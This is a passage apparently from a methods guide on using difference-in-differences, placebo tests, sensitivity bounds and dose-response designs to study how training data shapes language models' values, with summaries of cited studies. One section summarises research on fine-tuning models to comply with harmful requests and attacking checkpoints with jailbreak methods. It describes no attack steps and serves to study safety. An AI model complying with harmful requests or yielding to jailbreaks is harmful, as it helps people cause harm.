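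This is regression to the mean. When it comes from noise in the test, the researcher can fix it by collecting a fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint and using those as the baseline. In the example, both groups would then start at 20%, and the spurious effect would disappear.

Fresh answers don't help if the model really was worse on those topics at that checkpoint, but only for a while. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, models this situation for workers whom a training programme selects because their earnings are low. Let d be the size of the treated group's temporary dip relative to the controls, and ρ the share of it that survives from one period to the next. The treated group then gains on the controls by

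$$(1-\rho)\,d \quad\text{and then}\quad \rho\,(1-\rho)\,d$$

in the next two periods, whatever the treatment does. If a safety score dips by 10 points and half the dip survives each interval, the recoveries are 5 points and then 2.5. When the new data arrives one checkpoint after the developer's test, the 5 points appear as a warning before treatment and only 2.5 end up in the estimate. When the data arrives immediately, the estimate absorbs all 5. The sign to look for is a dip just before treatment. Economists call it Ashenfelter's dip, after the researcher who noticed that people's earnings fell shortly before they entered job training.

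Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated 10 million subjects under each of several processes. Trends were parallel whenever treatment did not depend on past outcomes. When it did, trends stayed parallel only when outcomes followed a random walk (each value starts from the last one, with no pull back to an average) and the controls were units not yet treated.

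Never-treated controls failed even with a random walk. If developers keep patching whatever goes wrong, the topics they never patch are those on which the model stayed well behaved, so choosing these topics as controls selects for good later scores. Topics that never enter training are clean controls for other purposes, but not when developers patch in this way. Shahn's rule of thumb is that difference-in-differences suits unintended effects better than intended ones. The method should be safer for testing whether extra maths data changed refusals than whether extra safety data did, because developers are unlikely to choose maths data based on refusal rates.

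Another possible fix is to pick controls that scored as badly as the treated topics before treatment. *What's Trending* describes an ongoing disagreement about this approach. Matching makes sense if developers chose topics by their scores, but it can create a bias where none existed. Suppose compliance is normally 30% on the treated topics and 20% on the others, with no trend in either. Matching on one checkpoint selects untreated topics that happened to be near 30% at that checkpoint. They then fall back to 20%, which makes the training data look 10 points more harmful than it was. Matching on an average of several checkpoints reduces this risk, but the researcher still needs to know how the developer chose the topics.

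### Related text seen earlier

Economists would treat the earlier example, in which similar essays had appeared in a previous stage, as a case of anticipation. Fenaroli gives an exact formula for how anticipation combines with a violation of parallel trends:

$$\text{effect} = \hat\tau + \varphi - \delta$$

where τ̂ is the difference-in-differences estimate, φ the effect already present at the baseline, and δ the amount by which the treated group would have outpaced the controls without treatment.

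The two corrections have opposite signs, but their causes can look identical. Suppose that in the interval before the essays, agreement rose by 6 points more on the treated topics than on the untreated ones. If the previous stage's essays caused that difference, then φ = 6 and the full effect is 12 + 6 = 18 points. If the topics were on different trends that continued, then δ = 6 and the effect is 12 − 6 = 6 points. Fenaroli shows that the outcomes alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

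With an open model, a researcher can search the earlier training text for the essays' arguments. The pattern of earlier scores may also help distinguish earlier exposure from different trends. In Fang and Liebl's *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025), anticipation shifts every estimate from before the early exposure by the same amount, while a difference in trends can vary from date to date. A single step therefore suggests earlier exposure and a steady slope suggests different trends, though a trend can also contain a step.

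If the search finds a clear first exposure, the researcher can move the treatment date back to it, but trends must then be parallel over a longer period. Pretraining often has no clear first exposure, because a corpus of trillions of tokens contains something about nearly every policy. In that case the study can only estimate the effect of additional text.

### Spillover between topics

Interference, or spillover, is likely in studies of values, as emergent misalignment shows. Suppose the essays caused 5 of the 10 points gained by the untreated topics. Then the background rise was only 5 points, the treated topics would have reached 45% without the essays, and the true effect on them is 62 − 45 = 17 points.

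Spillover can also make an estimate too large. Suppose the essays made the model more sceptical of other policies and lowered agreement on them by 3 points. Without the essays, agreement on these untreated topics would have risen by 13 points, so the true effect would be 9.

Checks on earlier checkpoints cannot detect this problem, because spillover begins when the treatment does. A sudden change in the controls at that point can reveal it, especially if the controls most like the treated topics change most. Suppose the untreated topics fall into three equal groups. Other tax policies gain 13 points, other economic policies 11, and unrelated policies, such as school uniforms, 6. The average gain is still 10 points, but the larger gains on topics more similar to the treated ones suggest spillover.

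Using only the unrelated policies as controls raises the estimate to 16 points. If spillover is positive everywhere and trends are otherwise parallel, the true effect is at least that large. But distant topics differ from the treated ones in more ways, so parallel trends are harder to defend. For values, even the most distant topics may also be affected by some spillover.

A separate training run avoids the dilemma. The researcher returns to the checkpoint before the essays and trains again with neutral text in their place. In this continuation of the example, the entries are percentages of agreement:

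| | Treated topics | Untreated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stage, both runs | 40 | 45 |
| After the stage, with essays | 62 | 55 |
| After the stage, with neutral text | 45 | 50 |
| Effect of the essays | 17 | 5 |

The comparison within the first run gives 17 − 5 = 12. The comparison between runs gives the two effects separately, without assuming that different topics would have moved in parallel. König and colleagues note that when whole runs are the units, interference would require one run's treatment to affect another run's outcome, and here the runs share no weights after they split. Comparing runs requires extra training and several pairs of runs with different seeds.

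Spillover is often worth reporting as a finding. Here, the essays raised agreement by 17 points on the topics they covered and by 5 points, or 29% as much, on topics they never mentioned, which is direct evidence of a change in the model's general disposition. If the treated topics make up a tenth of the policies that matter to users, the essays raise agreement by 0.1 × 17 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.2 points overall. The within-run estimate of 12 points is therefore too low for the treated topics and too high for the whole set.

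### Testing for earlier differences in trend

The usual check is to apply difference-in-differences to intervals before treatment, when the result should be close to zero. The entries here are changes in agreement, in percentage points:

| Interval | Treated topics | Untreated topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the essays | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Second before the essays | +5 | +2 | +3 |
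| Last before the essays | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| With the essays | +22 | +10 | +12 |

With the 24 pairs of topics in the design described above, each difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points. None of the three earlier differences is statistically significant, and many researchers would report that the trends were parallel.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test has little power. If the treated topics were gaining 3 points per interval on their partners, a test on one interval would detect this only about 25% of the time. Even in simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that a joint test over the earlier periods detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time.

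*What's Trending* explains why a missed drift is so damaging. Suppose the treatment has no effect, the drift continues unchanged after treatment, and the estimates before and after are equally precise. If the test detects the drift half the time, researchers will also find a "significant" effect half the time, ten times the 5% rate they think they are accepting. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) ran simulations modelled on papers in leading economics journals and found that drifts the usual tests would catch half the time often produced a bias as large as the estimated effect.

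Roth also showed that keeping only the studies that pass can increase the bias, because the last score before treatment is used in both the test for earlier drift and the estimate of the effect. Suppose the treated topics gain 3 points per interval on the controls, and their last score before treatment is 2 points too low by chance. The earlier drift then looks like 1 point and passes the test. The later gain includes the 3-point drift plus the 2-point error, so the bias is 5 points instead of 3. Studies with this kind of error are more likely to pass.

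Unlike the usual tests, an equivalence test assumes that the difference in trends before treatment is large, and rejects this only if the data shows that it is small. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied such tests to data from a well-known study of policing and crime, and concluded that differences in trend too small for the usual tests to detect might explain the estimated effects.

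A study can show at the 5% level that a difference lies within 3 points of zero only if the 90% confidence interval fits inside that range. With 24 pairs, the interval extends 3.8 points on either side of the estimate, so the test fails whatever the estimate is. The study would need at least 39 pairs to pass even if the measured difference were exactly zero, which is useful to know before training begins. Fang and Liebl apply a similar idea to the usual chart of estimates by date. They replace the line at zero with a band of tolerable bias, check that the estimates from before the intervention fit inside it, and count a later effect only where its confidence band lies outside it.

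If topics enter training at different dates, the researcher should calculate the pre-treatment differences separately for each group. *What's Trending* warns that in a two-way fixed effects regression, post-treatment effects can contaminate the coefficients for pre-treatment dates. The test may then fail when trends were parallel, or pass when they weren't.

### Placebo dates and topics

The earlier intervals in the table are placebo dates, since the essays should have no effect before training on them begins. The best placebo dates have the same suspected problem as the real one. For example, if training on the essays began at a stage boundary, an earlier boundary with a similar jump in the learning rate is a better test than an uneventful interval mid-stage.

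A placebo topic is one that received no data but should show the same bias as the treated topics. Suppose a developer flags 40 topics for bad behaviour but has safety examples ready for only 24 of them. Compliance falls by 12 points more on those 24 than on ordinary topics, and by 8 points more on the other 16. Regression to the mean then probably explains most of the apparent effect, leaving about 4 points for the examples. Unlike placebo dates, though, placebo topics leave open the possibility that spillover explains some of the 8 points, because the 16 topics resemble the treated ones.

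Researchers can use placebo topics to see how large an estimate chance could produce. They randomly label 24 untreated topics as "treated", compare them with the remaining untreated topics, and repeat this a thousand times with different selections. If 100 of the results are at least as large as the real estimate, that estimate could easily have arisen by chance. The test is especially useful when only a few topics received data, because the usual standard errors are then unreliable. The test assumes that treated and untreated topics vary by chance to a similar degree.

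Placebo outcomes are also easy to add. If the essays made the model more supportive of a wealth tax, it should agree less often with statements against the tax. If it agrees more often with statements on both sides, the training has probably made it more agreeable about the subject in general.

### How large a violation would overturn the result

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed asking how badly parallel trends would have to fail to change the conclusion, instead of asking whether they hold exactly. In the version that Leavitt (2026) sets out in *Beyond Pretrends*, the later deviation can be at most M times the largest earlier one:

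$$|\delta| \le M \max_v |\delta_v|$$

where v runs over the earlier intervals. The effect then lies between τ̂ − M max|δᵥ| and τ̂ + M max|δᵥ|. The largest earlier deviation in the table is 3 points. If the later deviation is no larger (M = 1), the effect is between 9 and 15 points. With M = 2 it is between 6 and 18. The range reaches zero at M = 4, which is called the breakdown value.

These figures ignore sampling error. Roughly allowing for the uncertainty in the 12-point estimate alone lowers the breakdown value to about 2.5. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals also allow for uncertainty in the earlier deviations, so imprecise early measurements make it harder, rather than easier, for a study to pass.

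The intervals must also be similar in length. If the essay stage lasted as long as four earlier intervals, a deviation of 3 points per interval would add up to 12 points. The breakdown value would then be 1, and the result would be fragile.

Whether a given M is plausible depends on what else changed. Within a stage with a constant learning rate and a shuffled mix of other text, the later deviation is unlikely to be much larger than any earlier one. At the boundary between SFT and DPO, where the objective, data and learning rate all change, a deviation three or four times as large is quite possible.

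Earlier exposure also changes how large a deviation would cancel the effect. Suppose the model had previously read essays against the treated policies, and that this lowered baseline agreement by 4 points. Then φ is −4 in Fenaroli's formula, and a deviation of 8 points, rather than 12, would be enough to cancel the effect. Fenaroli recommends plotting every combination of φ and δ at which the conclusion fails.

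Leavitt argues that bounds based only on earlier differences can give false reassurance. If the two groups had moved exactly in parallel before the essays, the largest earlier deviation would be zero, and the range would shrink to 12 points for every M. Yet in the table, neither group had gained more than 5 points in any earlier interval, and the untreated topics then gained 10. Something new affected them, and it might not have affected the treated topics equally.

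His alternative bases the bound on the largest gap between the control group's change during treatment and the earlier changes in either group. Here that gap is 10 − 2 = 8 points, so with M = 1 the effect lies between 4 and 20 points, and the breakdown value falls from 4 to 1.5. The true effect is above 12 if the controls jumped because the essays spilled over onto them, or because of something in the stage that barely touched the treated topics. The estimate is too high only if the same disturbance would have moved the treated topics even more than it moved the controls, so researchers most need to rule out that possibility.

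## Using differences in the amount of data

Some training stages affect every topic, so a study of them has no untreated group. The amount of training text still differs by topic, however. The amount or share of a kind of training data is called its dose, and a dose-response curve plots the outcome against the dose.

A researcher who chooses how much data a model is trained on is running an experiment. Most such experiments use fine-tuning, which takes little compute, though some researchers have varied the amount of text about AI in pretraining or trained models further on state media. When the amounts happen to differ between topics, data sets or released models, the relationship between the amount of data and a model's values is only a correlation until someone explains why the amounts differ.

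An effect that grows with the amount of data is still better evidence of causation than a single difference. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, note that Austin Bradford Hill counted this kind of graded response among the signs of causation. Deaths from lung cancer rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, so any rival cause would have to rise with cigarettes too. In a study of training, a change that affects all topics equally, such as a model becoming more agreeable in general, would raise scores by the same amount on every topic, so it could not explain a larger effect on topics with more data.

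A smooth dose-response curve doesn't rule out a confounder that varies with the dose. In an invented example, topics with 0, 100, 200 and 400 supportive essays gain 2, 4, 6 and 10 points of agreement, which form a straight line. The developer collected essays in proportion to each topic's news coverage, and the same corpus contains the news articles. If the articles caused all the gains, the line would look the same, however many doses the researcher added.

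### Mixing the opinions of two groups

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Yang Liu and five colleagues, is the most detailed experiment on varying the amount of opinion data. They took multiple-choice questions from American surveys and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used half of these questions for training (the covered questions), with 25 rewordings of each, and left out the other half (the uncovered questions). For Democrats and Republicans, this gave 100 covered questions, 2,500 training examples and 100 uncovered questions.

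The dose is p, the share of examples that carry the first group's answer. The team varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the questions and the number of examples the same. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, by DPO and then GRPO, or by GRPO and then DPO. GRPO is a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the average. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture under test, and earlier stages used an even split.

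If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's answer, the agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond its data:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 on the covered questions, so its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12. After SFT, DPO and then GRPO, with 80% Democratic answers in the last stage, agreement was 0.74 and amplification −0.06. It still clearly favoured the Democratic answers, but gave them less often than they appeared in its data. For Llama's SFT runs, amplification varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a single score of +0.12 would be modest evidence. The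 pattern across runs is much stronger evidence, because amplification on covered questions, averaged over mixtures, was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups.

Part of this amplification comes from the scoring, which uses only the model's most probable answer. A model that learns a 60–40 mixture perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, has an agreement of 1.0 because that answer is always the most probable. When the team instead compared the model's full probabilities with the spread of answers in each group, amplification was smaller but still positive. This score can also exaggerate amplification. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose one of two options, a model that gives that option 60% is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, and again scores 1.0. When the team trained and tested the models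 with written reasoning before each answer, agreement stayed close to the share in the data.

On questions not covered in training, the models also moved towards the group that dominated their data, but less far. Agreement changed mostly between mixtures of 30% and 70%, then levelled off. This may reflect a general political leaning that spread beyond the training topics, but the models had apparently also learned, in part, which option numbers to choose. When the team reversed the order of the answer options, the curves for covered questions mostly reversed too, so that more examples from a group led to fewer of its answers. On the covered questions about religion, the evangelical answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a habit of choosing high numbers could look like evangelical opinion. The data changed the answers, but a test with shuffled options is needed to show how much of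 the change reflects a preference about the issues.

### Earlier stages change the response

The effect of a mixture also depends on what the model has already learned. Liu's team used SFT to make eleven Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even balance with mixtures between 40% and 60% Democratic. After DPO on an even mixture, the checkpoints stayed close to where they had started, and the most partisan needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach a balance. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the eleven Llama checkpoints could not reach a balance with any mixture, nor could five Qwen checkpoints and eight OLMo checkpoints.

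The order of training stages also mattered. On the party questions, Llama's average amplification was 0.173 when DPO came last and 0.002 when GRPO came last. The team's explanation is that DPO makes the model confident, which removes the variety from its sampled answers to a prompt. The answers' rewards then barely differ, so GRPO has little to learn from. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so an earlier GRPO stage doesn't block it. As in *Value Drifts*, the learning rate may explain part of the difference between methods. SFT overwrote earlier preferences most easily, and its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO.

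Two models with the same score can also differ in how firmly they hold a preference. The team told models that favoured Democratic answers to ignore the question and give the Republican one. Among models with two training stages, the instruction changed 39% of the Democratic answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if it had already made the model favour Democrats.

A quasi-experiment that compares released models by the amount of some material in their DPO data also requires information about their SFT data. If developers who used more of the material in DPO also used more of it in SFT, the slope relating the DPO amount to the models' values combines the effects of both stages. Even if the two amounts are unrelated, a single slope averages over models that respond very differently to the DPO data.

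### A dose that shows in the weights

A dose-response study can measure changes in a model's weights instead of its answers, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. Their dose was the share of SFT examples in which the assistant complies with a harmful request, and the remaining examples were ordinary chat, maths and code. They tested 19 shares from 0% to 100% on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with ten runs per share on each model, which gave 760 checkpoints. Each run used 100 examples and 100 updates.

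For every checkpoint, the team subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. It then looked for the combination of two reference changes that came closest to the result:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

μ_C is the average change after purely harmful training, and μ_N is the average change after training on refusals and on harmless tasks. If the best fit gives μ_C a weight of 0.2 and μ_N a weight of 0.6, s_H is 0.25. Within each model, the rank correlation between the harmful share and s_H was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect ordering. However, s_H is not an estimate of the harmful share, because its range differs between models.

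Adding examples of harmful compliance also adds harmful requests, which might have changed the weights on their own. To test this, the team trained pairs of models on the same requests, in the same order and with the same seed, teaching one model in each pair to comply and the other to refuse. As the number of harmful requests rose, s_H rose in the models that learned to comply, while in those that learned to refuse it stayed much lower and generally fell. The rise in s_H therefore depends on what the model learns to do with the requests.

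s_H tracks behaviour less closely. The team attacked 300 other checkpoints with four jailbreak methods. The rank correlation between s_H and the attacks' success rate was 0.93 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.85 for OLMo and 0.72 for Mistral. These checkpoints came from several points in purely harmful, purely refusing and purely harmless training runs. The high correlations could come mostly from differences between the three kinds of training, so they provide little evidence about whether a model trained on 40% harmful examples behaves worse than one trained on 20%. A larger test with 10,000 varied examples per run gave correlations of about 0.89 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen.

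A quasi-experiment could use s_H where a developer publishes weights but not fine-tuning data, because s_H ranks checkpoints by how much fine-tuning data they received, even when outsiders cannot count it. It requires the original model and a set of reference runs, and Bao and colleagues tested it only on SFT.

### Count, share and what the data replaces

Bao and colleagues also asked whether the share of harmful examples matters or their number. They varied both, with data sets of 50, 100 and 200 examples. The share alone explained 92–97% of the variation in s_H, and the number alone 61–76%. Every run, though, had 100 updates of 16 examples, which makes 1,600 presentations in total, so smaller data sets went round more often. Four of the combinations show what this implies:

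| Examples in the data set | Harmful examples | Harmful share | Times the model saw a harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 640 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 320 |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 160 |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 320 |

The experiment shows that the number of different harmful examples matters less than their share. It cannot separate the share from the number of times the model saw harmful examples, because the last column is always proportional to the share. Comparing 100 updates at a 20% share with 200 updates at 10% would help separate them, because the model would see harmful examples 320 times in both cases.

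In another test, Liu's team kept the number of opinion examples at 2,500 and added up to 12,500 exam questions. This reduced the opinion examples from the whole data set to as little as a sixth of it, but the model still trained on each of them three times. Agreement followed the mixture much as before, and amplification fell only slightly. The share of Democratic answers among the opinions mattered far more here than the share of opinions in the whole data set, which had little effect. Researchers who report the effect of a share should therefore specify what it is a share of.

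When the total is fixed, adding data of one kind means removing data of another. Raising the Democratic share from 50% to 60% adds 250 Democratic answers and removes 250 Republican ones, and the curve cannot show which change caused the effect. Comparing three variants of one corpus would help. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 documents in favour of a policy and 1,000 against. Doubling both numbers leaves the share in favour at 50%. Doubling only the documents in favour raises the share to 67%, and so does removing half of those against. If the last two variants have the same effect, the share is enough to describe the dose. If the first variant also shifts the model, the count matters too. Neutral text should be used to keep the total amount of training the same in all three.

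### Political text as a natural dose

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* uses doses that nobody set for the purpose. Tanise Ceron and three colleagues sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia and had a language model label their stance on eight policy issues, such as social welfare and migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the lean of the data is

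$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, over many wordings.

The lean of the data and the stance of the model had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a data set. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each issue. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after SFT. Falcon2's was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Averaging reduces this uncertainty less than it would if the pairs were independent, because all seven use the same eight issues and five involve Olmo 3. The team describes the link as an association and doesn't claim that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

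Several other explanations would produce a similar correlation, and most of them are testable:

| Rival explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| All web text leans the same way, so any corpus would match | Correlate each model with corpora it was not trained on |
| Data and model both lean left, but the amount on each issue is irrelevant | Reverse the sign for right-wing policies and recalculate |
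| A later checkpoint inherited its stances from the base model | Relate changes in stance during a stage to how that stage's data differs from earlier data |
| The labelling model reads its own leanings into documents | Have people label a sample without knowing the model's results |
| Issues with a stronger lean also have more text or better sources | Compare issues with similar amounts and sources of text |

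The first explanation is a serious possibility because the four pretraining corpora lean in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. A model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. But the corpora do differ on a few issues. On liberal economic policy, the strength of the lean differs about twofold between the corpora of Pythia and Falcon2 and those of Olmo 3. If the amount of such text matters, the models' stances on that issue should differ in the same direction.

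The second explanation is easy to overlook because four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing. Suppose the data's lean on the left-wing policies is 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model's is 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. On the right-wing policies, the figures are the same but negative. The correlation is 0.98 across all eight policies but zero among the left-wing policies alone. The high correlation comes entirely from the data and the model both leaning left. Within each group of policies, more text in favour of a policy does not go with more support for it from the model.

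A count of political documents can also miss part of the dose. Liu's team had opinionated Llama models (the teachers) answer maths, common-sense and exam questions, then trained three smaller models (the students) on the answers. Although the training data contained no opinion questions, students of teachers with opposite leanings differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average in their agreement with the teachers' groups, compared with 63 points for the teachers. Much of Olmo 3's preference data consists of answers from another company's model, so a topic without visible political text may still have received a small dose.

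### Difference-in-differences with doses

Relating the change in each stance to the data that arrived in between is a form of difference-in-differences, but comparing one dose with another requires an additional assumption. In this invented example, a stage contains 0, 100 or 200 essays on each topic:

| Essays on the topic | Gain in agreement | Gain beyond topics with no essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
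| 100 | 18 | 8 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 |

If all three groups would have gained 10 points without essays, ordinary parallel trends hold. In that case, 8 points is the effect of 100 essays on the topics that received 100, and 10 points is the effect of 200 essays on the topics that received 200. The second hundred essays may still have added more than 2 points, because the developer may have given more essays to topics on which the model is slow to learn. If 100 essays would have moved the topics that received 200 by only 5 points, the second hundred added 5.

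Callaway and colleagues write this as a general result. Let ATT(a|b) be the average effect of a dose a on units that actually received the dose b. Then

$$ATT(200|200) - ATT(100|100) = \underbrace{ATT(200|200) - ATT(100|200)}_{\text{effect of the extra essays}} + \underbrace{ATT(100|200) - ATT(100|100)}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

which in the example is 2 = 5 + (−3). To interpret the difference between doses as causal, one can assume what they call strong parallel trends. For every dose, the topics that received it must have changed by as much as all topics would have changed, on average, at that dose. *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (2025) likewise needs an assumption about what would have happened under other doses, as well as under none.

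Earlier checkpoints cannot test the stronger assumption, because no topic has received any essays before the stage begins and the scores therefore cannot show which topics respond more. A study can pass every check for earlier differences in trend and still have a badly biased slope. It helps to know how the developer chose the amounts. If they reflect how much text was available, and availability is unrelated to how easily the model's views on a topic change, the slope is credible. In the design with 24 pairs of topics, the researcher could draw the number of essays for each treated topic at random, which would make strong parallel trends hold on average.

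The usual regression of the change in agreement on the dose adds a further problem. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that its slope mixes two comparisons:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\Delta}{\mu}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{V}{V + \rho\,\mu^2}$$

Here θ is the slope among treated topics only, and Δ is the average gain of treated topics minus that of untreated ones. The average dose among treated topics is μ, its variance is V, and ρ is the share of topics with no essays. Suppose the dose is in hundreds of essays, and equal numbers of topics received 100 and 200 essays. Then θ is 2 points, Δ is 9, μ is 1.5 and V is 0.25, so Δ/μ is 6 points per hundred essays. The regression gives 3.9 points per hundred if 10% of all topics are untreated and 5.6 if 90% are, even though the essays have the same effects in both cases.

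Yu therefore recommends reporting θ and Δ separately, because each relies on its own parallel-trends assumption and one can fail without the other. Δ requires treated and untreated topics to have the same underlying trend. θ, the slope, requires that the underlying trend among treated topics not vary with the dose, and that topics with larger doses not respond differently to the same dose. In Yu's reanalysis of employment in American counties with and without fracking, a test on earlier years rejected parallel trends for Δ but not for θ. Estimating θ also requires no untreated units, so it is the natural choice for pretraining, where a corpus has at least some text on nearly every policy.

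### Thresholds and doses nobody has tried

A straight line can hide a threshold. For example, suppose equal numbers of topics have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand documents, and the effects are 0, 0, 0, 12 and 12 points. The best-fitting line rises by 3.6 points per thousand documents. It implies that cutting the dose from 4,000 documents to 3,000 would reduce the effect by 3.6 points, and that cutting it to 2,000 would reduce the effect by another 3.6. In fact, the first cut would change nothing and the second would remove the effect entirely. Callaway and colleagues point out that regression gives most weight to changes near the average dose, so it is especially bad at describing a response concentrated at very low or very high doses. Plotting the average outcome at each dose first would reveal both problems. A researcher who can set the doses should then test more of them where the curve seems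 to bend.

Extrapolation is even riskier. The effect stopped growing at 3,000 documents, but the line above predicts 26.4 points for 8,000. In the experiments by Liu's team, agreement on uncovered questions levelled off at about 70%, but someone who had seen only mixtures between 40% and 60% would have expected it to keep rising.

Natural doses often cover a narrow range. Based on counts from Ceron's team, left-leaning documents make up 62–72% of the politically engaged documents in the four pretraining corpora, and 82–86% in Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data. None of the corpora is balanced or leans right, so comparing them cannot show how a balanced corpus would affect a model. If the effect of the left-leaning share on a model's views also levelled off at about 70%, training on the SFT or DPO data would lead to similar views despite the different doses. A researcher comparing the two could then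 wrongly conclude that the political content of the data hardly matters.

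## Using release dates, cut-offs and languages

The corpora that developers choose resemble one another too closely to reveal much about how data shapes values. Governments and publishers change the web more abruptly, usually for reasons unrelated to how a model answers questions. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found two such changes in a large public collection of English web pages from 2013 to 2025. They looked at pages from state media, a category that includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (The team applied its 2025 labels to every year. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

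Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. The number from controlled outlets changed far less.

Variation like this is close enough to random if its cause is unrelated to how the model would otherwise have behaved and it affects the model only through the text being studied. The 2024 jump probably meets the first condition, since publishers did not opt out because of how favourably any model described a government. It fails the second because they withdrew their science, sport and business pages along with their political coverage. The effect may also be too small to detect, since state media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of the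 English pages by 2025.

### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers have trained families of models on text up to successive dates. Each model is called a vintage. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, lists several families, and *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT.

| Family | Weights in each model | Cut-offs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | About 124 million | Every year from 2011 to 2022 | Each model from scratch, on Wikipedia revisions and news |
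| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Each model continues from the previous year's |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens of historical text |

Researchers built the first two families to test forecasts with models that could not have read about the outcome. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks the cut-offs of ChronoGPT's chat versions by having the models complete sentences about major events. The models were right in 76 of 80 cases when the event came before the cut-off and in none of 76 when it came after.

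Comparing adjacent vintages could show how an event changed a model's values. In an invented example, a banking crisis begins in 2008, and the entries are percentages of agreement:

| Statements in favour of | 2007 vintage | 2008 vintage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules for banks | 48 | 63 | +15 |
| Strict rules for other industries | 50 | 56 | +6 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 9 points. But the two vintages also differ in everything else that people wrote about banks in 2008. If an election campaign that year was partly about bankers' pay, the 9 points include its effect, because the comparison with statements about other industries removes only changes that all industries share.

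Each vintage may also be a single training run, so part of any difference between vintages could be due to chance. The other pairs of adjacent vintages can serve as placebo dates. TiMaGPT's 12 vintages form 11 adjacent pairs, so the largest change would fall in the year of the crisis by chance one time in 11, or 9% of the time. With ChronoGPT's 26 vintages, that drops to one in 25, or 4%. However, ChronoGPT's models are not independent runs. A quirk that the 2003 model picked up by chance may persist in every later model, and each later model has also had more training.

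Finally, people keep writing about an event for years. The 2008 vintage would contain the first reports of the financial crisis, but most of the books and inquiries about it would appear only in later vintages. Comparing the 2007 and 2012 vintages would include them, but it would also include five years of other changes.

### Adding only the later text

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) uses a design that avoids most of these faults. Liu trained a model with 294 million weights on Chinese books written before 1840, and a second model on the same text plus later court records and other later books, which made the corpus 2.7% larger. Liu then measured, decade by decade, how well each model predicted histories that neither had trained on.

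For events from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' prediction errors were within 2% of each other in every decade. The first model's error was 7% higher for the 1820s, 9% higher for the 1830s and 10–20% higher from the 1840s onwards. A second run of the first model stayed within 3% of the original in every decade, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Liu trained the extended model only once.

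The gap opened in the 1820s because the added records begin then. Officials did not compile the court records of the emperor who reigned from 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so a corpus of books written before 1840 has little about the two decades before its cut-off. A researcher who dated the treatment from the nominal cut-off would place it about 20 years too late.

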